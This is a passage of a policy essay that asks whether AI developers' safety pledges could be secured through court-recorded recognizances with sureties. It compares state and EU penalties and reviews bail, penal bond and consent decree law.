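# Recognizances for AI developers: could unfunded pledges backed by sureties secure safety commitments?

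## Safety promises by AI developers and the penalties for breaking them

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train AI models at the limit of what the technology can do. Since 2023 such companies have published promises about the gravest risks of their models, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. For more than two years, they risked little besides their reputations if they broke these promises. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since introduced fines for breaking some of them. A recognizance is an older device, a debt acknowledged in court that lapses if the debtor keeps a promise. Whether it could bind developers more tightly depends first on what they have promised and what penalties they now face for breaking those promises.

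### What developers have promised

The widest set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, and a few more joined later. Each promised to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and publish a document explaining how it would stay below them. In the most demanding commitment, each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard was good enough. The commitments were voluntary, and neither government attached a penalty to them.

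Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which states which risks the developer will test for and what it will do at set thresholds. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of their content takes an if-then form. For instance, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, the developer will block such uses and protect the model against theft before releasing it. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, went further and committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind.

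A developer writes its own framework, though, and can change it. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years.

### How the promises became legal duties

California was the first state to turn the frameworks into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. The text appears in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The statute defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts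 to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which is the duty that matters most here.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The developer must describe its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection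 of unreleased models against theft, and handling of risks from models it uses only internally.

The act lets developers decide how strict their thresholds should be. Singer and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that rules written too early could entrench the wrong practices, so the state should let companies design their risk management, make them disclose the evidence, and check it. ARI objects that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. Both descriptions fit the act, under which a developer can comply by promising little and doing what it promised.

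SB 53 also lets a developer make a material change to its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty applies only to departures from the framework in force, so a developer can avoid it by amending the framework before doing what the old version ruled out. The public can see the change and the reasons for it, and may criticize the developer, but the Attorney General can sue over the change only if the developer misstated something or missed the deadline.

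### What a broken promise costs

New York and Illinois have copied most of this design, including the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. The European Union's AI Act instead places duties directly on providers of general-purpose models.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can bring it | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
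| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Fines from 2 August 2026 |

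In December 2026, only the Californian and European penalties are in force. The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended and signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in 2026, and the Illinois figures from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in early July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed version, gives the same amounts. California, New York and Illinois all penalise a developer for not publishing a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, not reporting a serious incident, or failing, in the words common to the three texts, "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Illinois also penalises not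 commissioning the yearly independent audit that it alone requires.

These sums are small for the companies concerned. One million dollars is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer that can owe it, and a thousandth of the property damage that makes a risk catastrophic under the statutes. Even if the state discovered every breach, a $1 million fine would remove the profit only from breaches worth less than $1 million, and a few weeks' head start on a major release can be worth far more.

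The caps may limit penalties less than they appear to, because none of the three statutes explains how to count violations. An Attorney General could argue that each day, or each model, is a separate violation. At the New York and Illinois rates, it would take 334 violations to reach $1 billion. The argument has a weakness in those two states, because both laws set a separate penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a required disclosure statement. This suggests that legislators would have specified daily penalties for other violations if they had wanted them.

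California and New York both considered larger penalties. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments to SB 53 lowered its maximum penalty from $10 million. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that New York's maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before the amendment lowered both to their present level. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied the penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million. The California and New York legislatures each considered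 a $10 million maximum and settled on a tenth of it, which bears on any proposal for a much bigger sum.

There is a case for keeping the fines low. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. If the main purpose is to get developers to write down what they do, a heavy fine for departing from the document could defeat that purpose, because a company that fears the fine will write a vaguer document. The same concern applies to any instrument that increases the penalty for breaking a promise but lets the party making the promise choose its wording.

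The European fine can be much larger. Its maximum of 3% of turnover exceeds the €15 million floor once turnover passes €500 million, so the percentage would apply to almost any company that counts as a large developer in California. A company with €10 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €300 million in the EU, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaching the AI Act itself, which requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A provider's failure to follow its own framework may be good evidence of such a breach, but is not automatically one. The Commission sets the fine within the maximum based on the gravity and duration of the infringement.

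A developer can owe damages as well as fines. The state laws leave other legal duties intact, so people injured by a model can still sue under ordinary liability law. But a developer that skips a promised test owes no damages if nobody is injured, so a penalty for breach has to apply even when no harm results.

### Federal law and California's next step

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI safety law, but the executive branch has shown that it can impose costs far above any state fine. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme and objects that such decisions follow no settled rules. Because developers cannot tell in advance what conduct will lead to a restriction, these decisions are a poor way to enforce a particular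 promise.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework is one of several federal proposals. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced the state laws with a single standard. ARI wants any such replacement to be narrow and to follow only from a strong federal law. Members of the Congress that takes office in January 2027 have shown interest in stricter rules, but a bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Meanwhile, the state laws are vulnerable. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington research institute, and SB 53's own terms say it does not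 apply where federal law preempts it.

California is considering a move away from self-written promises. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026. The state, instead of companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has pledged to move quickly on legislation. State-set standards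 would answer ARI's objection that nobody requires the promises to be adequate, but none of the headline proposals changes the $1 million cap.

### A conditional debt with a guarantor

In a recognizance, the developer would be the principal, the party whose conduct the pledge is meant to secure. It would acknowledge before a court that it owes the state (the obligee) a fixed sum, say $1 billion. The debt would become void if the developer met a stated condition, such as completing certain tests before releasing a model. Nobody pays or deposits anything at the outset. A third party, the surety, agrees to pay if the developer breaks the condition. The surety might be an investor, a business partner or a company that gives guarantees for a fee. After a breach, a court can declare a forfeiture, the formal decision that the sum is due. Bail is a familiar example, in which an accused person pledges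 money against a promise to return for trial.

A large conditional debt backed by a guarantor could exceed the American fines and give a second party, with its own money at stake, a reason to watch the developer. It would add less to the European fine, whose maximum is already large, but it would still add the guarantor and a sum that the developer has accepted in advance. None of the three state laws requires a bond or a surety from a developer, and neither does ARI's list of minimum conditions for a federal law. A pledge would also need a condition that stays the same when the developer amends its framework, which SB 53 does not provide.

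## How a recognizance works in court

Judges and magistrates have taken recognizances since medieval times, and they still do in several countries with English-derived law. They usually use them to get an accused person back to court on a given day. The procedure matters for an AI developer's pledge because a recognizance creates a debt whose legal strength comes from the way a court records it.

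### A debt that performance cancels

William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century commentaries became the standard account of English law, called a recognizance "an obligation of record", meaning that the court's official record proves the debt. The 1810 Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Recognizance* preserves the traditional wording, in which the person "doth acknowledge to owe to our lord the king" ten pounds. The defeasance is the term that cancels the debt once the person does what they promised.

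Suppose a man acknowledges a debt of £10 to the king, on condition that he attends the next criminal court in his county. He owes the money immediately, although the king cannot collect it yet. If he attends, the debt is cancelled and he pays nothing, but if he stays away, it becomes unconditional. Nelson wrote for a New York court in *People v. Anable* that those who gave the pledge then "became absolute debtors to the people for the amount of the penalty", the people being the state.

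Acknowledging a recognizance and recording it are separate steps. In *People v. Kane* (1847), another New York case, Justice Beardsley described the old practice. A magistrate stated the obligation and its condition aloud, the people giving the pledge agreed, and the court kept a short note that nobody had to sign. An official later wrote a formal record and filed it in the court where the accused had to appear. There was only a memorandum until the record was filed, but the filed record was conclusive, so the debtor could no longer deny the pledge or dispute its terms.

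At common law, the creditor could have the debt collected without suing first, as if a court had already given judgment. The New York Supreme Court's *Gildersleeve v. People* describes the same power and adds that the debt attached to the debtor's land. New York had abolished both rules by the time of *Kane*, so the state had to bring an ordinary action for debt. A legislature that adapted the recognizance for AI developers would have to choose between the common-law version and New York's later one.

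In *Kane*, the defendant had signed a recognizance before the recorder of Albany, a city judge, promising that Murray would appear to answer a forgery charge. When the state sued for the money, the defendant objected that its claim did not state the facts that gave the recorder power to grant bail. Beardsley agreed, but Chief Justice Bronson and Justice Jewett outvoted him. Bronson distinguished a burden that a court imposes on an unwilling party from one that "springs from his own voluntary act". Someone who volunteers for the debt cannot escape it just because the state's claim leaves out those facts.

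By the same reasoning, a developer could raise few technical objections to a pledge it had chosen to give. But both judges thought that an official needed legal authority to take the particular kind of recognizance offered. So a judge could not accept a pledge about testing AI models merely because a developer offered it.

A recognizance also spares the state from proving a loss. Someone who sues for breach of contract normally has to show what the breach cost, and the court bases damages on that amount. To enforce a recognizance, the state produces the record and shows that the condition failed. Beardsley thought a claim needed nothing else. This matters because the state can rarely calculate its loss when a defendant fails to appear, or when a developer skips a safety test and nobody is harmed. If a private contract fixed a payment far above any likely loss, a court could refuse to enforce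 the payment under the rule against contractual penalties.

The accused owed the king nothing before the hearing, so the "existing" debt is largely a legal fiction. An ordinary promise to pay £10 on default would cost him just as much, but the fiction changes the proof and the procedure.

### From default to payment

A well-documented modern forfeiture occurred after Julian Assange, founder of the leak-publishing website WikiLeaks, fled while on bail. Sweden sought his extradition from Britain in 2010, and the High Court in London allowed bail that December. The magistrate who dealt with the default recorded each step in the judgment, *Professor Tricia David and Other Sureties for Julian Assange* (Riddle, 2012).

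Nine people entered into recognizances as sureties, and the court also held a cash security. According to The Independent's *Julian Assange supporters ordered to hand over £93,500 after he skipped bail*, the nine had pledged £140,000 in total. After a court ordered Assange's extradition in February 2011, the sureties renewed their pledges, which now ran until he surrendered for removal. He lost his last appeal in June 2012. On 19 June he entered the Ecuadorian embassy in London and claimed asylum. The police wrote to him there, requiring him to come to Belgravia police station at 11:30 on 29 June, but he did not go.

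On 27 July the court declared the recognizances forfeit and summoned each surety to "show cause", or give a reason for not paying. Under section 120 of the *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980*, the court must make this declaration when an accused person fails to appear before it as the recognizance requires, but it can decide whether each surety pays the whole sum, part of it, or nothing.

American courts once called aloud for the defendant and his sureties before declaring a forfeiture. In the Illinois case *Van Blaricum v. People* (1859), someone called the defendant's name three times, then called the two sureties three times and demanded that they produce him. When nobody answered, the court entered the default on its record and declared the forfeiture.

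At the hearing on Assange's sureties, their lawyers asked for a delay because Assange might have a reasonable excuse and had not yet had the chance to argue it. Riddle allowed a month, partly so that the sureties could try to persuade him to surrender, but refused to wait for Assange himself, since an absconder may stay away for years and the sureties' finances may change in the meantime. Riddle thought a court would no doubt return the money if a missing defendant turned out to have been kidnapped or critically injured. Nelson cites a New York decision that similarly excused a default because the accused was in jail in another county on the appointed day.

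On 8 October Riddle ordered the nine to pay £93,500 by 6 November. Anyone who had not paid by then had to appear before him that afternoon and might have to show why they should not go to prison. The order came a little over fourteen weeks after the default, in a simple case where nobody disputed that Assange had stayed away.

### Fault, means and the power to reduce

The order came to about two-thirds of what the sureties had pledged. Riddle started from the position that sureties should forfeit the full sum, because courts would lose confidence in them if they could easily avoid paying. He treated fault as relevant but not decisive. A surety who has done everything possible still owes the whole sum unless the court chooses to reduce it. If blameless sureties were automatically excused, a defendant could protect his friends by hiding his plans from them, and Assange had told his sureties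 nothing in advance for much the same reason.

The sureties pointed out that the police had not warned them about the letter requiring Assange to surrender. Riddle answered that the police had no duty to warn them, and that they had followed the case closely enough to know extradition was imminent. He accepted their good faith and said he respected them. But they had refused to press Assange to leave the embassy, and one of them, Vaughan Smith, said that pressing him would be a betrayal. They had also known from the start that Assange feared removal to the United States, and they could have withdrawn. It counted in their favour that a surety can hardly foresee a walk into a London embassy, which takes less preparation than a flight abroad, and that there was still a realistic chance the police would arrest Assange when he left.

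The sureties' finances appear to have affected how much they had to pay. Tricia David, a pensioner whose £20,000 was a large part of her and her husband's savings, had to pay £10,000. Smith, who said that losing £20,000 would hurt his family and employees, had to pay £12,000. Caroline Evans, who also pledged £20,000 but gave no details of her finances, had to pay £15,000. Riddle did not explain each figure, but the pattern suggests that he reduced the sums by about a quarter for the circumstances of the case, and by more for sureties with limited means.

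The High Court had already held that the effect of payment on a surety's means was a relevant factor for magistrates to consider. LCCSA's *R v Stipendiary Magistrate for Leicestershire, ex parte Shindo Kaur* (1999), a case note from an association of London criminal solicitors, describes how a magistrate ordered a surety to forfeit £150,000 and fixed three years in prison for non-payment. The court found that he had not properly considered his powers.

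A court's power to reduce the sum would make it easier to accept a large pledge for AI safety, because the court could avoid ruining a company or its surety over a trivial breach. But a debtor should also expect to pay less than the amount on the document, and a developer with good lawyers would discount the sum accordingly. Arguments about household savings would not help a large investor, but arguments about fault might. A surety could say that the developer had concealed the breach and that no outsider could have found it. Under Riddle's approach, concealment does not by itself release the surety, and a statute for developers would probably have to keep that rule.

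### With and without money down

People often use "bail" for several arrangements that put the risk in different places.

| Arrangement | What someone pays before release | What happens on default |
|---|---|---|
| Own recognizance with a stated sum | Nothing | The accused owes the sum |
| Recognizance with sureties | Nothing | The sureties owe the sums they pledged; the accused may owe one too |
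| Cash deposit | The required deposit, returnable if the accused complies | The court can keep the deposit |
| Commercial bail bond | A fee to a bail company, which the accused normally does not get back | The bail company owes the sum and usually has a right to recover it from the accused |

In the United States, release on one's "own recognizance" now often means a bare promise to appear, with no sum attached. The older form, in which the accused pledges a sum, survives there as the unsecured appearance bond. The commercial bond is also mainly American. The accused loses the fee even after attending every hearing, so the incentive to attend has to come from the bail company's claim for repayment or from the threat of arrest.

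The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Antic* (2017) explains why courts seldom need cash. Kevin Antic faced drug and firearms charges in Ontario. He offered sureties who would pledge money, but the judge reviewing his bail also wanted a cash deposit. The Criminal Code allowed both together only for people from outside the province or more than 200 kilometres away. The judge struck down that restriction as unconstitutional and required $100,000 in cash. Antic spent many months in custody before he could raise it.

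The Supreme Court reversed the ruling. It reasoned that a pledge and a deposit create the same financial incentive, because in both cases the accused or the surety loses the money if the accused breaches. The judge had worried that Antic might not expect the state to collect from his surety, his elderly grandmother. The court rejected this as speculation, but agreed that sureties would be useless if accused people came to believe the state would never collect.

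The court said that a pledge is equivalent to a deposit only if the accused or the sureties have assets that the state can reasonably recover. A court already holds a deposit, but the amount it can recover from a pledge depends on what the debtor still owns at the time of default. The court also noted that no evidence showed better compliance with sureties than with the accused's own recognizance. *Antic* therefore supports the claim that a developer need not hand over cash, but not the claim that adding a surety improves compliance.

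### The law today

England and Wales have gone furthest in separating the surety's debt from the accused's duty. Under the *Bail Act 1976*, a court may not take a recognizance from an accused person for his own surrender. Instead, he has a legal duty to surrender, and section 6 makes it a crime to fail to do so without reasonable cause. The court may still require sureties, who enter into recognizances, and it may require a security, which is something of value given in advance.

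English sureties guarantee very little beyond attendance. A court can attach many other conditions to bail, such as staying away from witnesses, but the *Bail Act 1976* lets it make a third party answer for them only when a parent or guardian agrees to secure the compliance of someone under seventeen, and then for no more than £50. By comparison, friends pledged £20,000 for Assange's attendance. A surety for a developer's whole safety programme would take on a kind of responsibility that sureties almost never have under English bail law.

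Canadian law ranks the forms of release from least to most restrictive, and the prosecution must show why each less restrictive form is inadequate before a judge considers a more restrictive one. In *Antic*, the order was a promise without conditions, a promise with conditions, a recognizance without sureties, a recognizance with sureties, and finally cash. Parliament has since reworded the provisions, which now refer to a promise to pay instead of a recognizance. Committee testimony on openparliament.ca describes the same basic order, from release without conditions to a cash deposit with an optional surety. Judges must also ask what the accused can afford. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a sum beyond the readily available means of the accused and the sureties amounts to a detention order. English courts consider means again after a default, when deciding how much a surety must pay.

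American federal law still allows release on the accused's own conditional debt. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 directs judges to release people on personal recognizance or an unsecured appearance bond, unless this would not reasonably assure their appearance or would endanger others. Under the bond, the accused promises to pay a sum set by the judge but pays nothing at the time. If the accused breaches a condition of the bond, the court must declare the bail forfeit, but it can set aside some or all of the forfeiture if justice does not require it.

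Section 20 of Australia's federal Crimes Act 1914 lets a court release a convicted offender who gives security, by recognizance or otherwise, to be of good behaviour for up to five years. The court can also sentence the offender to prison and order release on a recognizance after part of the term. John Khoo was sentenced to one year and eleven months for insider trading, with release after fourteen months on a recognizance to be of good behaviour. An offender who breaks such a condition risks serving the rest of the sentence, which may matter more to him than the money he pledged.

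### Appearing in court and behaving well

Some recognizances, like the Australian example, have little to do with trials. *Recognizance*, an entry in an old law dictionary, lists promises to keep the peace and to be of good behaviour alongside promises to appear. According to Feldman (2009), English magistrates who think someone is likely to commit an offence or breach the peace can require a recognizance for a set period, sometimes in a set sum such as £100. The person may have a clean record and may have come to court only as a witness. The magistrates can imprison anyone who refuses, so the agreement is voluntary only in form. Bronson's argument in *Kane*, that a person who chose the debt has little cause to complain, is much weaker here.

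Canada has the same power, which lawyers there call the common law peace bond. *A History of the Common Law Peace Bond* (2001) traces it to twelfth- and thirteenth-century England and finds its limits uncertain because successive judges extended the conduct it covers. Vagueness was also the problem in *Hashman and Harrup v United Kingdom* (1999). An English court had bound over two hunt protesters for £100 each to keep the peace and be of good behaviour, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled that "good behaviour" was too imprecise to tell them what they must not do.

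Bad behaviour is also harder to prove than a failure to appear. A judge can see that the accused is absent, but someone has to notice bad behaviour, bring it to court and show that it breaks the condition. The *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* reflects this difference by requiring the court to declare a forfeiture when an accused person fails to appear, but allowing it to do so for a broken promise of peace or good behaviour only after someone makes a formal complaint.

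A developer's promise to follow its safety framework resembles a promise of good behaviour, because it covers many acts over a long period and people can disagree about whether a particular act was a breach. A promise to file an independent evaluator's signed report with a court before releasing a named model is much closer to a promise to appear, because the court can check whether the report arrived. But this promise is narrower, since a report that arrives on time can still describe poor tests, just as an accused person who attends every hearing can still commit crimes in between.

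### What the model takes for granted

The Assange case also shows that a court can punish sureties and still fail to bring in a defendant it cannot reach. He was still in the embassy in February 2018, more than five years after the court had ordered his friends to pay (Westminster Magistrates' Court, 2018). A developer that moved its training to another country could create a similar problem, although the court could still collect from any assets the developer left behind.

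The nine sureties owed money because a man did not reach a police station by a stated time. Few safety commitments are that definite. Without an equally clear trigger, a court would have to decide what the developer had promised before it could declare any pledge forfeit.

The court also relies on sureties who can pay and who have some connection with the accused. Under section 8 of the *Bail Act 1976*, it may consider a proposed surety's financial resources, character and previous convictions, and closeness to the accused, whether through family, place of residence or otherwise. A magistrate can ask a pensioner about her savings, but it is harder to judge whether an investor could pay $1 billion while the AI industry is in trouble.

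All of these arrangements rely on the threat of prison. An accused person who cannot offer acceptable terms may stay in custody, and one who absconds can face arrest and a criminal charge. A surety who does not pay may also be imprisoned. But a court cannot imprison a company. A developer that declined to give a pledge could keep training and releasing models unless a statute let the state withhold something the developer needed, such as permission to release them.

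## What legal form a developer's pledge could take

A developer could not bind itself today by acknowledging a debt of $1 billion in court, because none of the frontier AI laws authorises a judge to accept such a pledge. It could sign a private agreement to pay the same sum if it skipped a promised test, but English and American courts have for centuries refused to enforce some agreements of this kind because they consider the sum a penalty. A recognizance avoids this problem because the debtor owes the money to the state under public law.

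### The penal bond and the penalty rule

The recognizance had a private counterpart, the penal bond with conditional defeasance, which people in England used for many larger contracts from the fourteenth century onwards. The debtor sealed a document acknowledging a debt, often for much more than the bargain was worth, and the back of the document stated the condition that would void the bond. In one case from 1557, a man had bound himself to pay £400 unless he paid 20 marks, about £13, by a certain day. The creditor could sue for the £400 as a debt, without proving any loss.

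In the sixteenth century, the Court of Chancery, which could stop people from using their strict legal rights unfairly, began to prevent creditors from collecting the full sum of a bond if the debtor paid the actual damages, interest and costs. It reasoned that the parties had really meant the bond as security for the underlying promise. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Acts of 1696 and 1705 then let the ordinary courts assess the creditor's real loss and limit him to that amount, and by the end of the eighteenth century judges treated this procedure as compulsory.

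Chancery helped debtors only where money could compensate for the creditor's loss. In 1720 Lord Macclesfield refused relief from forfeitures that "were never intended by way of compensation, for there can be none". Money likewise cannot compensate for a skipped safety test that harms nobody.

As bonds fell out of use, judges turned their attention to contract clauses that fixed a sum for breach. They enforced a clause if the sum was a genuine estimate of the likely damages. If the sum was out of all proportion to any likely loss, they struck the clause out and left the creditor to prove ordinary damages. A creditor who had contracted for a safety test would often have no damages to prove.

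### The test in Cavendish

*Cavendish* relaxed the English rule. Talal El Makdessi and a fellow shareholder had sold 47.4% of a Middle Eastern advertising group for up to $147.5 million, under a contract that cut off El Makdessi's later instalments if he competed with the business. The court upheld that clause and, in a case heard at the same time, an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, the charge protected the turnover of parking spaces and paid for running the scheme, and both interests went beyond recovering a loss.

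Under the new test, a clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in performance. That interest can include deterring breach, but not punishing it. Lords Neuberger and Sumption relied on a 1914 case about the tyre maker Dunlop, which could collect £5 for every tyre a dealer sold below the list price. Undercutting could have wrecked Dunlop's distribution system, even though a single cheap sale cost it nothing. They added that when well-advised parties of similar strength have negotiated a contract, courts should strongly presume that the parties are the best judges of what is legitimate.

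A government could make Dunlop's argument about AI, saying that one skipped test may do no harm, but a system of testing before release will not last if developers can skip tests cheaply. It is uncertain whether that would justify $1 billion, since the sum still has to be proportionate.

Careful drafting might avoid the penalty rule. In England, the rule applies only to sums due on a breach of contract. If a developer never promises to run a safety test, but agrees to pay $1 billion whenever it releases a model without one, the UK Supreme Court would call the payment a conditional primary obligation, which cannot be a penalty. But judges look at the substance of a term, and the old penal bonds were also worded as simple debts until Chancery looked behind the wording. The safest version leaves the developer really free to skip the test and pay, which is a weaker commitment than a promise to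 test. Even this would not work in Australia, where the High Court held in 2012, in a case about bank charges, that the rule can apply without a breach.

American courts are stricter and generally compare the fixed sum with the loss, so it has to be a reasonable forecast of harm that would be hard to prove. They usually refuse to enforce a sum chosen to frighten the other side into performing, even if the reason for wanting performance is legitimate. Most leading developers are American, so a private pledge would probably have to meet this standard.

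### Four possible forms

| Form | Obligee | Full sum without proof of loss? | Who can release the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract or deed | The other party | In England, if proportionate to a legitimate interest; in the United States, usually only if a reasonable forecast of loss | The other party |
| Bond required by statute or licence | The state | Yes, if the statute makes the sum a penalty | The legislature, or whoever it authorises |
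| Consent decree with stipulated penalties | The government body that sued | Yes, on the agreed terms | The government can usually waive penalties; the court must approve changes to the decree |
| Recognizance imposed after an offence | The state | Yes, subject to the court's discretion | The court |

Apart from the penalty rule, a private pledge is weak because the obligee can forgive the debt. A cloud company that held the pledge and earned billions from the developer might quietly agree to a later test date. A safety charity would be harder to persuade, but it would have more trouble showing an interest worth $1 billion. Rival developers who all gave the same promise would have a better claim, because each loses business if another releases a model early, but they could agree to drop the promise together.

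A developer could make its pledge in an ordinary contract with the state, for example when the state buys AI services. In a 1904 Scottish appeal that *Cavendish* discusses, the House of Lords let Spain collect £500 for every week that a shipbuilder was late in delivering warships, although a navy earns no profits that a court could use to measure the loss. The penalty rule still applied to that contract, but a state can avoid the rule by requiring the bond in legislation.

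### A railroad's bond to Rhode Island

The leading American authority is *Clark v. Barnard*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1883. The Boston, Hartford & Erie Railroad wanted to extend its line from Providence to the Massachusetts border, where it would join a track to Boston. Rhode Island's legislature passed an act permitting this in 1869, but the act would take effect only if the company gave the state a $100,000 bond within ninety days of the end of the session. The act required "sureties satisfactory to the governor". In the bond, the company acknowledged that it and its successors owed Rhode Island $100,000, a debt that would become void if it completed the railroad before 1 January 1872.

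The company paid $100,000 to the city of Boston, which promised in a certificate to pay that sum to Rhode Island's treasurer on demand after 1 December 1869. Rhode Island accepted the certificate from the company in place of sureties. In October 1870 the company went bankrupt without having done any work on the line.

The assignees, who were collecting the company's assets for its creditors, sued to stop the treasurer, Samuel Clark, from cashing the certificate. They argued that for more than two centuries a bond had secured only the creditor's actual loss. Rhode Island admitted that it could not prove any loss to itself or its residents, and the lower court gave the assignees the money.

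The Supreme Court reversed that decision and awarded Rhode Island the full $100,000. Justice Matthews accepted the assignees' rule as broadly right for bonds between private parties, but gave two reasons why it did not apply here. One was that neither side had intended the bond to compensate the state. Rhode Island as a government could lose nothing if the company failed to build, and nobody could calculate the loss to public trade. If the legislature had trade in mind, it had itself set the measure of that loss by fixing the sum. Demanding a bond would have been "a vain and senseless thing" if the state had to hand the security back whenever it could not prove damage.

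The other reason was that the $100,000 was a statutory penalty for failing to perform a statutory duty. Courts of equity could relieve people of harsh bargains, but they could not reduce a penalty that a legislature had set. Matthews relied on an earlier ruling by Chief Justice Taney about bonds that shipowners gave the federal government against misuse of a vessel's registration papers. Taney had asked how the United States could ever prove its losses from such misuse. Congress had set the sums by the size of the ship, and if juries assessed damages instead, the owner of a small ship might pay more than the owner of a large one.

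The assignees also claimed that the company's Connecticut charter gave it no power to make the deal. The court answered that in Rhode Island the company was a Rhode Island corporation, subject to that state's laws. A developer's creditors might similarly argue that the developer had no power to make a pledge its directors had given. A statute that expressly authorised the pledge would make that argument harder to win.

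Changed circumstances would seldom excuse the debtor. Matthews repeated the rule that a debtor who can no longer meet the condition still owes the money unless an act of God, the law or the party owed the money prevented performance. The law must be one that binds the state where the debtor gave the pledge. He cited a case in which bail sureties had to pay even though the accused missed court because he was imprisoned in another state. By analogy, a foreign government's order would not excuse a developer bound in California, but a federal order might.

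*Clark* strongly supports a statutory bond with a fixed sum, but it gives weaker support to an unfunded one. Rhode Island collected from the city of Boston, which was solvent and already had the railroad's money. Without the certificate, the state would have won only a $100,000 claim against a bankrupt company. The trigger was also unusually simple, since the company had not started the line.

### Settling a lawsuit with fixed penalties

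American government agencies often settle lawsuits by consent decree. The agency sues, the two sides agree on what the defendant will do, and a judge issues the agreement as a court order. Decrees in pollution cases commonly include stipulated penalties, which are fixed sums the defendant must pay for each day or instance of non-compliance. The agency does not have to show that a breach, such as a late report, hurt anyone. The court that issued the decree can rule on disputed breaches and punish disobedience as contempt.

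A consent decree would suit AI commitments because it can set out technical duties in detail and attach a different sum to each. But the government needs a claim to settle. A developer facing a fine of at most $1 million per violation under SB 53 has little reason to accept a decree that puts $1 billion at risk. It might accept one after many violations, or after an accident that exposed it to much larger claims.

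An Australian settlement shows how much a regulator's ability to secure a pledge depends on having a case to drop. According to Comcare's *Undertaking to deliver national WHS initiatives* (2025), after an incident seriously injured a worker, the waste company Cleanaway promised the workplace safety regulator that it would spend more than $900,000 on safety measures over two years. In return, prosecutors withdrew a criminal charge.

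### Recognizances that companies have given

Australian courts take recognizances from companies. Federal law lets a court bind a convicted offender with a recognizance, or discharge an offender without conviction on a similar pledge. *Commonwealth Penalties*, a guide by the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers, explains that a convicted offender either deposits money or makes an unfunded pledge to forfeit a sum after a breach.

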